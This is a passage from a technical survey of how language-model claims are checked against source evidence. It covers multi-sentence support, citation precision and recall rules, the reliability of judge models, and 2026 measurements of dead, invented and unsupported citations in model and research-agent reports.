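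*FactKG* (2023) uses the same form for claims checked against a database. One claim connects the ship AIDAstella with the town of Papenburg through a shipbuilder it doesn't name. The database supports the claim if, for some company x, it contains both "AIDAstella, shipbuilder, x" and "x, location, Papenburg".

Both parts must be about the same x. Suppose the source had s1 but replaced s2 and s5 with "Rui Alves, who painted the Harlow Bridge, was born in Porto." Each part would have a supporting sentence, but the designer and the person born in Porto would be different people, so the source would not support the fact.

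In *A Graph-based Verification Framework for Fact-Checking*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) break a claim into triplets of subject, relation and object, with placeholders for anything unnamed. They count the claim as supported if one assignment of names to placeholders makes every triplet match the evidence.

In their example, the claim is that Christopher's daughter founded the school where his sister Kathleen was principal. In the evidence, his daughter Elizabeth founded St Hugh's College, but Kathleen was principal of Somerville. A program that checks "the school" separately in each part of the claim might accept both parts. Under the rule, the claim fails because no single school fits both. The rule also requires different placeholders to stand for different things, which is slightly too strict because, for instance, a bridge's designer and owner could be the same person.

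#### Which unknown to identify first

When a claim has several unknowns, the order in which a system identifies them can matter. In *GraphCheck*, Jeon and Lee (2025) discuss a claim about a musician in the group Tall Birds who also plays percussion for a band formed in Issaquah, Washington. Their system chose the wrong person when it looked for the musician first, but when it started with the band, it found Modest Mouse and then the right musician, Davey Brozowski.

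Their method therefore tries up to five orders and accepts the claim if every part has support in at least one of them. They tested it on HoVer, a dataset of claims whose evidence is spread over several Wikipedia articles. The next table gives F1 for the verdicts, averaged over supported and unsupported claims. In the last two columns, the system received the right articles along with those it had found.

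| Articles needed | Claim judged whole | Claim split, one order | Claim split, up to five orders | Judged whole, right articles supplied | Split, up to five orders, right articles supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 73.4 | 77.6 | 78.5 |
| 3 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 63.5 | 66.8 | 68.9 |
| 4 | 59.7 | 52.5 | 55.8 | 63.2 | 66.6 |

Trying more orders helped most with claims that needed four articles. Splitting those claims worked better than judging them whole, but only when the system had the right articles. If an article is missing, the system may fill in a wrong name and use it in every later step. Jeon and Lee got a better result, 63.1, by judging the claim whole first and splitting it only if it failed. The verdicts came from Flan-T5-XL, a 2022 model, so a current model might make fewer wrong identifications.

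Splitting a claim also helps less if the evidence isn't matched to its parts. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 claims from Twitter posts about breaking news into 1,169 parts. Annotators marked a minimal set of sentences for each part. A language model judged the claims better when each part came with its own evidence, but splitting didn't help, and often made the verdicts worse, when every part came with the evidence for the whole claim. Evidence extraction systems don't have this matching in advance because they have to produce it themselves.

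### Four causes

#### No single sentence scores high

Most methods begin by scoring sentences one at a time. For the claim about the designer's birthplace, even a perfect entailment model would score s1 and s2 as low as s6, because neither entails the claim alone. Word overlap is a cruder measure but can do better, because s1 shares "designed the Harlow Bridge" with the claim and s2 shares "born in Porto".

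Alt and colleagues found that an entailment model ranked evidence poorly when a claim needed several sentences to support it, and did worse than a method based on similarity of meaning. They hypothesize that entailment models often score a sentence containing part of the evidence not much higher than a neutral one, but they did not test this directly.

#### Pronouns and names link sentences

Sentence s2 depends on s1 to explain who Marr is. If s2 read "She was born in Porto", its connection with the bridge would be even harder to see. In a long article, the sentence that introduces a person may come several pages before the one that gives their birthplace.

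In an example from *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model correctly answered a question about Alberic III. Three neighboring sentences together supported the answer, but the model cited only the one that named Alberic, which did not establish the relationship that the answer described. In the LAQuer experiments, by contrast, the selected passages often gave the details but not the subject.

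#### Interchangeable sentences crowd out complementary ones

Sentences s3 and s4 both give the opening date of the Harlow Bridge. A method that scores each sentence separately does not lower the score of s4 after choosing s3. If both score well, they can take the top two places and leave out the evidence for the designer.

The same thing happened with a claim that compulsory national service in Australia lasted from 1951 to 1959. One source sentence mentions the National Service Act 1951, another reports the first call-up notice that April, and a third records the decision to end call-ups in November 1959. The third sentence and either of the other two are enough to support the claim. When a language model ranked all the candidates in one pass, it put both 1951 sentences and two others ahead of the 1959 sentence, so a reader would have needed five sentences instead of two.

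#### Combinations multiply

If checking sentences one at a time can't reveal joint support, a method has to check groups. A source with 40 sentences has 40 single sentences, 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, for a total of 10,700 sets. Including groups of four adds another 91,390. Because of the problem's link to Set Cover, no known shortcut is fast in every case, and the shortcut in the merging search causes it to lose s2.

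Checking more sets of sentences also creates more chances for error. A source with 40 sentences has 780 possible pairs. Suppose that only one pair is sufficient and that the judge wrongly accepts one insufficient pair in a hundred. It would accept about eight wrong pairs along with the right one. The same error rate on the 40 single sentences would produce less than one wrong answer on average.

A model can avoid listing the groups by deciding on every sentence in one pass, but its accuracy can also fall as the number of candidates grows. Dasgupta and colleagues tested sets of three supporting passages mixed with increasing numbers of irrelevant ones. Their untrained model became steadily worse at telling the two kinds apart. Adding irrelevant text without asking for more decisions did much less harm, so the number of decisions seems to matter more than the length of the input. Training on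 sets of different sizes largely prevented the decline, which suggests that the problem isn't inherent to the task.

### Finding some of the evidence but not all of it

These causes have a larger effect when a claim needs several supporting sentences, because missing one can make the rest insufficient. If a method finds each of three necessary sentences 85% of the time, and its errors are independent, it finds all three only about 61% of the time.

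*CURATOR* reports both kinds of result for three datasets not used to train its evidence selection. The table compares the trained model with a standard ranking model that scores each passage separately. Each model could return up to 512 tokens.

| Dataset | Evidence found, separate scoring | All evidence found, separate scoring | Evidence found, CURATOR | All evidence found, CURATOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
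| Fact checking | 74.6% | 55.3% | 84.7% | 70.4% |
| Financial reports | 80.6% | 50.6% | 84.5% | 58.3% |
| Legal contracts | 78.5% | 67.6% | 86.7% | 79.8% |

On the financial reports, CURATOR found 84.5% of the evidence on average but missed some of it for more than two questions in five. An incomplete result isn't always insufficient, because the annotators' evidence may include sentences that repeat one another.

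Two other studies had similar results. *ReGround* (2026) tests whether models can find the parts of a scientific paper that a reviewer's comment refers to. When a comment depended on several parts, no model reliably ranked all of them near the top, even when given the kinds of evidence to look for. Larger models were only slightly better. *DuSE-Bench* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants on questions that required both earlier conversations and documents. The assistants often answered correctly without citing all the evidence the answer needed.

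The missing sentence is often in text the model has already read. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models answered medical questions and attached word-for-word quotations to their claims. The quotations fully supported only 37.1% of Claude Opus 5's claims. A second model then searched the sections Claude had read and found enough additional evidence to raise the figure to 85.1%. The second model may have been too generous, but the difference is large enough to suggest that Claude often left out evidence it had read.

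### How scores fall as the evidence set grows

The most direct measurements come from the January 2026 paper by Alt and colleagues. Their benchmark has 1,000 claims from three datasets:

| | FEVER | HoVer | WICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| Candidate sentences per claim | 12.8 | 34.0 | 41.8 |
| Reference sets per claim | 2.1 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Sentences in the smallest reference set | 1.3 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

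Each method ranks all the candidate sentences for a claim. The score depends on how many extra sentences a reader must read beyond the smallest set that supports the claim. It is 1 for no extra sentences, 0.5 for one, and 0.33 for two. These scores are then averaged over all claims.

Alt and colleagues tested four kinds of method. The first used an entailment model to score each sentence. The second turned the claim and the sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then ranked the sentences by how close they were to the claim. The third used a language model trained to rank text, and the fourth used a general language model, either GPT-4o (2024) or Qwen3-235B (2025). Where possible, they compared ranking all the sentences in one pass with choosing one sentence at a time.

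| Method | One sentence needed | Two needed | Three or more needed | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Similarity, one pass | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Similarity, one at a time | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Trained ranking model | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o, one pass | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, one at a time | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
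| Qwen3-235B, one pass | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-235B, one at a time | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

Every method did worse when a claim needed more sentences to support it. GPT-4o was nearly perfect when one sentence was enough, but its score fell to 0.51 when three or more were needed. Results varied widely around the average. With the language models, a reader who hadn't found enough evidence in the first six sentences usually had to read many more.

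The entailment model did far worse. It scored 0.05 for the largest sets, about the same as a random order, which averages 0.047 when a claim has 34 candidates and a single reference set of three sentences. The model was fairly good at recognizing a sentence that supports a claim by itself, but almost useless when the claim needed several.

#### Set size or longer lists?

Part of the decline may come from differences between the datasets rather than from joint support. Claims that need one sentence come mostly from FEVER, where the average claim has 13 candidates. Claims that need more come mostly from HoVer and WICE, which have about three times as many candidates per claim. Their claims also differ in style and are often more complicated. Alt and colleagues report scores by set size only for the three datasets combined, so these effects are hard to separate.

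The score of a random order shows roughly how much the length of the list matters. With a single reference set, a random order would score about 0.24 for one sentence among 13, 0.15 for a set of two among 13, and 0.06 for a set of two among 34. Lengthening the list from 13 to 34 sentences therefore lowers the random score as much as adding a second sentence to the set does. A good method depends less on chance, but a longer list still gives it more chances to make mistakes.

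Comparing methods on the same claims avoids this problem. When the evidence grew from one sentence to two, the entailment model's score fell by 0.55 points and the similarity method's by 0.35. Both methods had the same longer lists, so length alone is unlikely to explain the difference. It is more consistent with entailment models giving low scores to sentences that support a claim only in combination.

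#### Choosing one sentence at a time

Choosing sentences one at a time improved GPT-4o's score from 0.69 to 0.75. The share of claims with no unnecessary reading rose from 56.2% to 62.9%. The score improved slightly for claims that needed one sentence (0.02), and more for those that needed two (0.09) or three or more (0.07). These comparisons use the same claims, so the length of the lists can't explain the improvements.

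In the Harlow Bridge example, a model might choose s1 first because it names the bridge and its designer. With s1 in its input alongside the remaining candidates, the model can then choose s2, which gives the designer's birthplace. It can also pass over s4 once it has chosen s3, because s4 then adds nothing. The method still needs at least one necessary sentence that looks useful by itself, to give it a good starting point. It also requires one model call for each place in the ranking.

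The same approach didn't help the entailment model, whose overall score fell from 0.31 to 0.29. Each of its training examples used a single sentence as evidence, so it was not suited to judging several sentences joined together.

The instructions may have made joint support harder to find. Alt and colleagues told the language models that relevant sentences should provide clear evidence "without requiring inference". This discourages a model from choosing s2, which is useful only if the reader infers that Marr is the designer. The step-by-step method may have done better partly because the model could consider later sentences in combination with those already chosen.

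#### A stronger model

Alt and colleagues also tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, on half of the benchmark to save money. When it chose one sentence at a time, o3 scored 0.88 and avoided all unnecessary reading for 79.4% of claims. GPT-4o scored 0.83 on the same half, 0.05 less than o3. GPT-4o's score of 0.75 on the full benchmark isn't comparable with o3's score, because the half used to test o3 was evidently easier.

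The smaller o3-mini scored 0.87, but reasoning models were not always better than ordinary ones. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 0.63, compared with 0.83 for the ordinary version. The reasoning version often discussed the sentences at length without choosing one, and the program then used their original order. Models have improved a great deal since o3, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do.

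#### What readers did with the rankings

GPT-4o's step-by-step ranking helped students reach the right verdict on 94% of claims in the user study, compared with 74% for a fixed set of sentences. Each of the five students made 20 decisions with each method, so each percentage is based on 100 decisions. No student saw the same claim twice.

Wrong verdicts were rare with both methods, at 1% with the ranking and 3% with the fixed sets. Nearly all the difference between the methods came from claims the students could not decide. This suggests that the fixed sets usually failed because they left something out, which is what we would expect if complementary sentences are hard to find. The students also read more than they needed for 35% of claims with the fixed sets and 10% with the ranking.

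In the comparison, students who used ranking had an advantage because they could keep revealing sentences until they had enough, while students who saw a fixed set could not ask for more. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from access to the other candidates rather than from the quality of the ranking. This is still useful to designers of such systems, because a reader who can ask for another sentence can recover from a mistake in the selection.

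### Whether larger units would help

If single sentences often lack context, a system could cite larger units. Wang and colleagues tested this in an April 2026 paper by dividing documents into units of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 consecutive sentences and asking four open models (8 billion to 120 billion parameters) to answer 585 questions. The models always saw the whole document, and only the size of the numbered units they could cite changed.

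A language model graded the citations for each statement. Precision was the share of cited units that contained relevant information. Recall was 1 if the cited text together fully supported the statement, 0.5 if it partially supported it, and 0 otherwise. F1 was the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

#### Controlling for the amount cited

Larger units would have an advantage if they led models to cite more text, so Wang and colleagues compared only statements that cited similar numbers of sentences. For example, a statement citing eight single sentences would be in the same group as a statement citing one eight-sentence unit. The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B.

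| Sentences cited | Smallest unit tested | F1 | Best unit | F1 | Largest unit possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 1 | 0.51 | 2 | 0.59 | 2 |
| 4–7 | 1 | 0.51 | 4 | 0.69 | 4 |
| 8–15 | 1 | 0.37 | 8 | 0.67 | 8 |
| 16–31 | 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.68 | 16 |
| 32–63 | 4 | 0.50 | 32 | 0.69 | 32 |

The main analysis excluded the first row and covered 16 combinations of model and amount cited. A single sentence was never the best unit. The best unit had four or eight sentences in 12 combinations and 16 or 32 in the other four. Answer accuracy changed little, ranging from a 2.3% fall to a 4.4% rise depending on the model.

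The preference for four to eight sentences partly reflects how the groups were formed. A statement that cites seven sentences can't contain a unit of eight, so four was the largest size available in that group. In nine of the 16 combinations, the best unit was the largest available.

The groups may also contain different kinds of statement. Llama-3.3-70B cited between 8 and 15 sentences for 339 statements when using single-sentence units and for 1,077 when using eight-sentence units. A single eight-sentence unit is enough to put a statement in this group, but a model restricted to single sentences has to choose at least eight. It may do that mostly for complicated statements or when it is unsure which sentences matter. The comparison controls for the amount of text cited but not for the difficulty of the statement.

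#### Does the scoring favor larger units?

Larger units raise precision automatically, because one relevant sentence makes a whole unit count as correct. Suppose a model cites eight neighboring sentences, one of which fully supports the statement. If the model cites them separately, precision is 1/8, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.22. If it cites them as one unit, all three scores are 1, even though the reader gets the same text.

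Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is more lenient toward larger units, but argue that this doesn't explain their results. They say recall depends on all the cited text together, so dividing it differently can't change the score. If larger units were just easier to score well on, recall should not fall as units grow, yet it peaked below the largest possible unit in 15 of the 16 combinations. They also note that a model could get high precision with single sentences by citing only the best one. Instead, the models added irrelevant sentences, which suggests that the models can find the right part of a document but not the exact sentences.

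Larger units are not better in every way, as the argument about recall shows, but the improvement in F1 may still not be real, because it comes largely from precision, the measure in doubt. Recall is also closer to what evidence extraction requires, since it measures whether the cited text is sufficient. When models cited 4 to 15 sentences, recall was highest with units of one or two sentences in seven of eight combinations. Larger units had higher recall mainly when models cited more text.

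The point about irrelevant sentences is stronger. When the models cited 8 to 15 single sentences, only 30% to 39% were relevant, so choosing exact sentences was difficult. But the grader judged each unit separately for precision, so it could reject a sentence such as s2 that matters only in combination with another. The scoring may therefore have been too harsh on single sentences as well as too generous to large units. Counting the relevant sentences inside each unit would correct the generosity to large units, but a fair test would also have to judge those sentences together.

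When Wang and colleagues graded 200 statements themselves, they often had to read the surrounding text if the units were one or two sentences long. With units of 16 or more sentences, most of the work was finding the relevant part. A system could avoid both problems by showing a short passage and highlighting the minimal evidence set within it, though evidence from distant parts of a document would still need more than one passage. Wang and colleagues did not measure how quickly or accurately people could check the different units.

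## Whether a model's citations support its claims

When a model cites its sources, a checker only has to test whether those sources support its claims. This still takes much of the same work as evidence extraction, because models usually cite whole documents or web pages rather than specific sentences.

### The steps of a check

Checking a citation takes four steps:

1. Isolate the claim that the citation covers.
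2. Open the cited source.
3. Find the sentences in it that support the claim.
4. Judge whether those sentences, together with any from other sources cited for the same claim, support all of it.

Checking a citation can require guessing which claims it is meant to support. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that assigns a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. Suppose a model writes "The Harlow Bridge opened in 1931. Its designer was born in Porto" and puts a citation to s5 at the end. The program would test s5 against both sentences and find that it doesn't support the opening date. If the citation was only for the designer's birthplace, the fault is that the date has no citation.

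Many automatic checks give a judge model the claim and the whole source and ask only whether the source supports the claim. The judge doesn't identify the supporting sentences, so a reader who doubts its verdict has to search the source themselves.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao and colleagues defined two scores for their benchmark ALCE, citation precision and citation recall, which later studies still use or adapt. Unlike ordinary precision and recall, these scores rely entirely on an entailment model's judgments rather than a reference set.

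Let s be a statement and C the set of passages cited for it. Let φ(P, s) be 1 if the model classifies the concatenated passages in P as entailing s, and 0 otherwise.

- The citation recall of s is 1 if C contains at least one passage and φ(C, s) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- A passage c in C is irrelevant if φ({c}, s) = 0 and φ(C \ {c}, s) = 1. In words, c doesn't support s alone, and the other passages support s without it.
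- The citation precision of c is 1 if s has a recall of 1 and c is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

The recall of a whole answer is the average over its statements, and the precision is the average over its citations.

#### When two citations give the same fact

Suppose a model writes the original Harlow Bridge sentence, which gives both the designer's birthplace and the opening date, and cites s3, s4 and s5. Together they support both facts, so citation recall is 1. Precision requires a test of each citation:

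- Sentence s3 doesn't support the whole statement alone, and s4 and s5 support it without s3, so s3 is irrelevant.
- Sentence s4 doesn't support it alone either, and s3 and s5 support it without s4, so s4 is irrelevant.
- Sentence s5 doesn't support it alone, but s3 and s4 don't support it without s5, so s5 is relevant.

Precision is therefore 1/3. But deleting both "irrelevant" citations would leave only s5, which does not support the opening date, so recall would fall to 0.

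The test overcounts surplus citations because it puts each citation back before removing the next. When two citations give the same fact, each adds nothing while the other is present, so both count as surplus. The removal procedure for finding a minimal set leaves surplus citations out as it goes. If the test did the same, s4 would be necessary once s3 was gone, and the test would count one surplus citation instead of two, for a score of 2/3.

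The rule also treats redundant passages inconsistently. Two passages that each support a whole statement both count as relevant, which fits the decision not to require a minimal set, but if they each support only the same part of the statement, neither counts.

Gao and colleagues acknowledged this flaw in an appendix and pointed to a better rule, which Liu and colleagues had used with human annotators in 2023. Under that rule, a citation that partially supports a statement counts as precise if the statement's citations fully support it together but none does so alone. The Harlow Bridge citations would score 3/3. But the rule needs a judge that can recognize partial support. TRUE, the entailment model in ALCE, gives only yes-or-no answers, and ChatGPT did poorly at the task in 2023.

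Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, judge each citation using yes-or-no answers about support. They count a citation as relevant if it supports the statement alone, or if some group of the other citations supports the statement only when this citation is added. Sentence s3 is relevant because s5 is insufficient alone but sufficient with s3, and s4 is relevant for the same reason. The paper's formula omits the condition that the group be insufficient without the citation, so taken literally it would make s6 relevant if the model cited it along with s3, s4 and s5. With that condition included, and as long as adding a sentence never removes support, a citation is relevant exactly when it belongs to a minimal supporting set within the cited sentences.

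| Sentences cited | Recall | Precision, ALCE | Precision, Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| s3, s5 | 1 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| s1, s2, s3 | 1 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| s3, s4, s5 | 1 | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| s1, s2, s3, s5 | 1 | 1/4 | 4/4 |
| s3, s5, s6 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| s1, s3 | 0 | 0/2 | 0/2 |

Both rules give full credit for joint support and reject s6. They differ only in how they score overlapping citations, which ALCE penalizes too heavily and the newer rule doesn't penalize. Qian and colleagues report both scores because some readers want few citations and others want many.

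The choice of precision rule can change how models compare. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, GPT-3.5 had an ALCE precision of 51.9 and Llama-3-8B had 64.8. Under the newer rule they scored almost the same, 67.6 and 67.5, probably because GPT-3.5 had cited more overlapping passages.

#### Sentences without citations

ALCE gives every uncited sentence a recall of 0, including ones such as "Next, I will answer the question from the following aspects." Qian and colleagues therefore leave an uncited sentence out of the average if the retrieved passages, taken together, don't support it. This avoids penalizing harmless remarks, but it also leaves invented claims unpenalized. If a model wrote without a citation that the Harlow Bridge had won a prize, no passage would support the claim, so it wouldn't count toward the score. It is safer to decide separately whether a sentence needs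 a citation, as several later studies do.

High citation scores also don't guarantee a good answer. Gao and colleagues tried copying the first two sentences of the top search result and citing that result. Citation recall and precision were both 98.7, compared with 73.6 and 63.0 for ChatGPT, but the copied text contained less than half as many of the correct answers as ChatGPT's responses.

### How far to trust an automatic judge

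All of these scores depend on the judge. Gao and colleagues compared TRUE with human annotators and found that it agreed with them on recall for 85.1% of statements and on precision for 77.6% of citations. Cohen's kappa was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision. The annotators accepted about a third of the citations that TRUE flagged as irrelevant. TRUE made these errors largely because it could not recognize partial support.

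An automatic judge becomes less reliable when a system also uses it to choose answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On ASQA, this raised automatic recall by 8.6 percentage points, from 75.3 to 83.9, but recall as judged by people rose by only 4.6 points. The gap was smaller on ELI5, a set of how and why questions, where automatic recall rose by 10.2 points and human-judged recall by 8.9. Selection improved the citations but also favored answers that the judge overrated.

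Large language models did somewhat better as judges, though early results were modest. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) reports about 85% accuracy for GPT-4 but warns that this result may be biased, because the answers came from Microsoft's New Bing, which also ran on GPT-4. *AttributionBench* (2024) tested fine-tuned GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open models and found automatic evaluation still very challenging. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims) of only about 80%.

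Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that entailment is a poor stand-in for citation quality because an entailment check uses only the cited source. Their method also uses the user's question, the rest of the answer and the passages that the model retrieved but didn't cite. A judge with that information can detect that a better source was available, which neither of ALCE's scores can do. They report that their automatic scores correlate strongly with human ratings. Entailment is still the right test for the narrower question of whether a cited source supports a claim.

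#### Validations from 2026

Recent judge models agree with people much more on some material than on other material. *Verifiable by Construction*, the study of quotations in medical answers, had two people label 70 pairs of claims and quotations as fully, partially or not supported. The DeepSeek model used as the judge had a kappa of 0.86 with one annotator and 0.81 with the other, compared with 0.85 between the annotators. In every disagreement, the judge was stricter than the person. Both annotators accepted all 30 pairs that the judge had labeled fully supported.

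*Verified Misguidance* (2026) found similar agreement for GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. The model's kappa against the majority view of three annotators ranged from 0.79 to 0.88 on five classifications of citation failures.

Agreement was lower for long research reports. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers checked 80 claims and their citations. The judge agreed with them on 69% of claims and 75% of citations. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researchers found less than fully supported. Leaving out one system, whose claims were hard to interpret, raised agreement to 75% on claims and 81% on citations.

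Strictness also differs between judges. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges each agreed with one annotator on 90.1% to 95.0% of 101 claims. But GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the other annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly. Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient and agreed least with both annotators.

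The spread is most likely due to differences in how difficult the material is. Comparing a claim with a short quotation is easier than checking a research report, which may contain vague claims and cite several long pages for each. Validation on one kind of text is therefore weak evidence of performance on another.

A judge with high agreement can also make a large error in the overall support rate. Suppose a judge is wrong about 10% of supported claims and 10% of unsupported ones, and a model's citations support 95% of its claims. Out of every 100 claims, the judge will accept, on average, 85.5 of the 95 supported ones and 0.5 of the 5 unsupported ones. It will report 86% support instead of 95%, and about two-thirds of the claims it rejects will be supported. On a test sample with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, the same errors cancel out, so studies that use balanced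 samples can make a judge look better than it will be in use.

#### Hiding citations and restoring them

In *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2024) took 100 political claims with numbered evidence passages and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 write explanations that cited the passages. To test the citations, they hid every citation to one passage and asked readers which sentences should cite it, rather than asking them to judge support. If the citations are accurate, readers should put them back where the model had them.

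Sixty-eight annotators took part, with five working on each claim. The F1 scores compare the sentences the annotators chose with the sentences that originally carried the citation. GPT-4 scored highest, with 0.74 when it selected its own evidence and 0.63 when people selected the evidence. GPT-3.5 scored 0.53 and 0.52, and LLaMA2 scored 0.49 in both cases.

Readers see the whole explanation, so pronouns and names cause less trouble than when a judge sees one sentence at a time. The method can also reveal missing citations, because readers may choose a sentence that the model left uncited. But matching a passage to a sentence doesn't establish that the passage supports it. A reader could easily match s5 to the Harlow Bridge sentence by the word "Porto", although s5 doesn't include when the bridge opened. Readers' mistakes can also lower the score.

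Xing and colleagues then gave the same task to programs. Language models agreed with the readers much more than entailment models did, probably because, like the readers, they were given the full explanation. Their absolute scores are hard to trust, however, because they varied widely with the model used. Of the explanations GPT-4 wrote from human-selected evidence, 31% passed as fully attributed when GPT-4 restored the citations, 66% when GPT-3.5 did, and 19% when Mistral-7B did.

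### What checks find in 2026

#### Links to pages that don't exist

The simplest failure is a citation whose link doesn't work. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links in reports from ten models, mostly from 2025. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the links didn't work. The researchers then looked for each dead link in the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages, and classed it as invented if the archive had no copy. By that measure, the models had invented 3% to 13% of their links, though this would include any real pages that the archive had missed.

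Two of the ten systems were research agents, which search the web repeatedly and then write a long report. Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave 113 links per question, and 13.3% of them were made up. OpenAI's agent gave 41 links per question, and 3.5% were made up, a lower share than for most of the ordinary models with web search.

Dead links are a largely solvable problem. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links and let them correct their answers. The share of links confirmed as dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated requests.

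#### The right document and the wrong passage

Even when a citation's link works, the reader may still have to search the source for the evidence. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, follow every claim with a document number and a word-for-word passage from that document. They tested this system, FullCite, on three question sets: ASQA, BioASQ (biomedicine) and ExpertQA (32 fields).

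One version relied on instructions alone. Another restricted the model's choice of each next word so that it could produce only a valid citation and text copied from the document. In the third, a program replaced an inexact quotation with the closest passage in the cited document. The table gives F1 for documents and then for passages. Its last row is for a comparison method that writes the answer first and then searches the documents for support.

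| Method | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, instructions only | 33.9 / 12.8 | 58.1 / 6.2 | 56.4 / 5.6 |
| Qwen, restricted | 74.6 / 55.1 | 43.4 / 17.4 | 65.8 / 27.2 |
| Qwen, quotations corrected | 81.0 / 61.9 | 49.3 / 24.2 | 53.9 / 28.4 |
| Gemma, instructions only | 18.2 / 12.4 | 36.6 / 28.8 | 42.2 / 16.0 |
| Gemma, restricted | 39.4 / 30.0 | 38.9 / 20.8 | 56.1 / 27.3 |
| Gemma, quotations corrected | 53.2 / 41.8 | 43.4 / 20.9 | 44.2 / 30.1 |
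| Search after writing | 93.7 / 75.1 | 47.4 / 16.8 | 82.5 / 32.7 |

In every row, the models found the right documents more often than the right passages. Correcting quotations greatly improved Qwen's results on passages. Qwen also found more of the right documents on ASQA, but the corrections can't explain that, because the program doesn't change which document the model cites. A more likely cause is that both stricter versions let the model retry up to three times after an invalid citation.

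The test design explains part of the gap between documents and passages. ASQA questions came with only 1.6 documents on average, so there were few wrong ones to choose. BioASQ's annotators had marked its reference passages, but ASQA and ExpertQA list only reference documents, so Yeginbergen and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini extract passages from them. They reviewed the results by hand and discarded about 850 questions whose documents contained no explicit evidence. When they used the same procedure on BioASQ, the extracted passages shared about 85% of their words with those the annotators had marked.

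A model could also get no credit for citing a good passage that differs from the reference. This probably happened often, because GPT-5.4 gave every version's citations high average scores for supporting the claims they followed. The low passage scores are better evidence that small models don't reproduce the reference evidence than that their citations fail to support their claims.

#### Working links and unsupported claims

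Onweller and colleagues tested the citations in reports from research agents. They gave 14 models 130 research questions and checked separately whether each link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim's facts. A language model made the last two checks. A citation failed the factual check if the page contradicted the claim's facts, didn't mention them, or left the judge uncertain. The next table shows the results for six of the models.

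| Model | Link works | Same topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For most of these models, only about half of the citations supported their claims. A reader who opens the links and sees pages on the right subject could easily miss this. The last column, which the paper calls "factual accuracy", measures whether the cited pages support the claims, not whether the claims are true.

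Onweller and colleagues tested two models with limits of 2 to 150 uses of their search tools. As the limit rose, the share of facts supported by the cited sources fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the scores for links and topics stayed above 92%. The researchers think the models confuse facts from different sources when they read too many sources.

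Part of the decline may come from the scoring, because the judge saw one citation at a time. If a model cited s3 and s5 for the Harlow Bridge sentence, both citations would fail because neither supports both facts, even though together they are a smallest sufficient set. A model that reads more pages may well write more sentences that draw on several of them. The rule that applies a citation to the uncited sentences before it could also lower the scores. The figures show clearly that relevance is a poor sign of support, but they probably understate how many claims had enough support from their citations together.

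#### Where the errors enter

A research system often consists of several agents, each a language model with its own job. Searchers summarize pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the agent responsible for a bad citation. The method compares each sentence an agent writes with the input that agent received, assuming for the moment that the input was correct.

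Suppose an orchestrator receives a note that the Harlow Bridge opened in 1931, with a citation, and another that its designer was born in Porto, without one. It could make four kinds of error:

- Hallucination: it writes that the bridge opened in 1932, which no note supports.
- Uncited input reliance: it repeats the fact about Porto, for which it has no source.
- Uncited output: it gives the date but drops the citation.
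- Insufficient citations: it combines facts from two cited notes but keeps only one of the citations.

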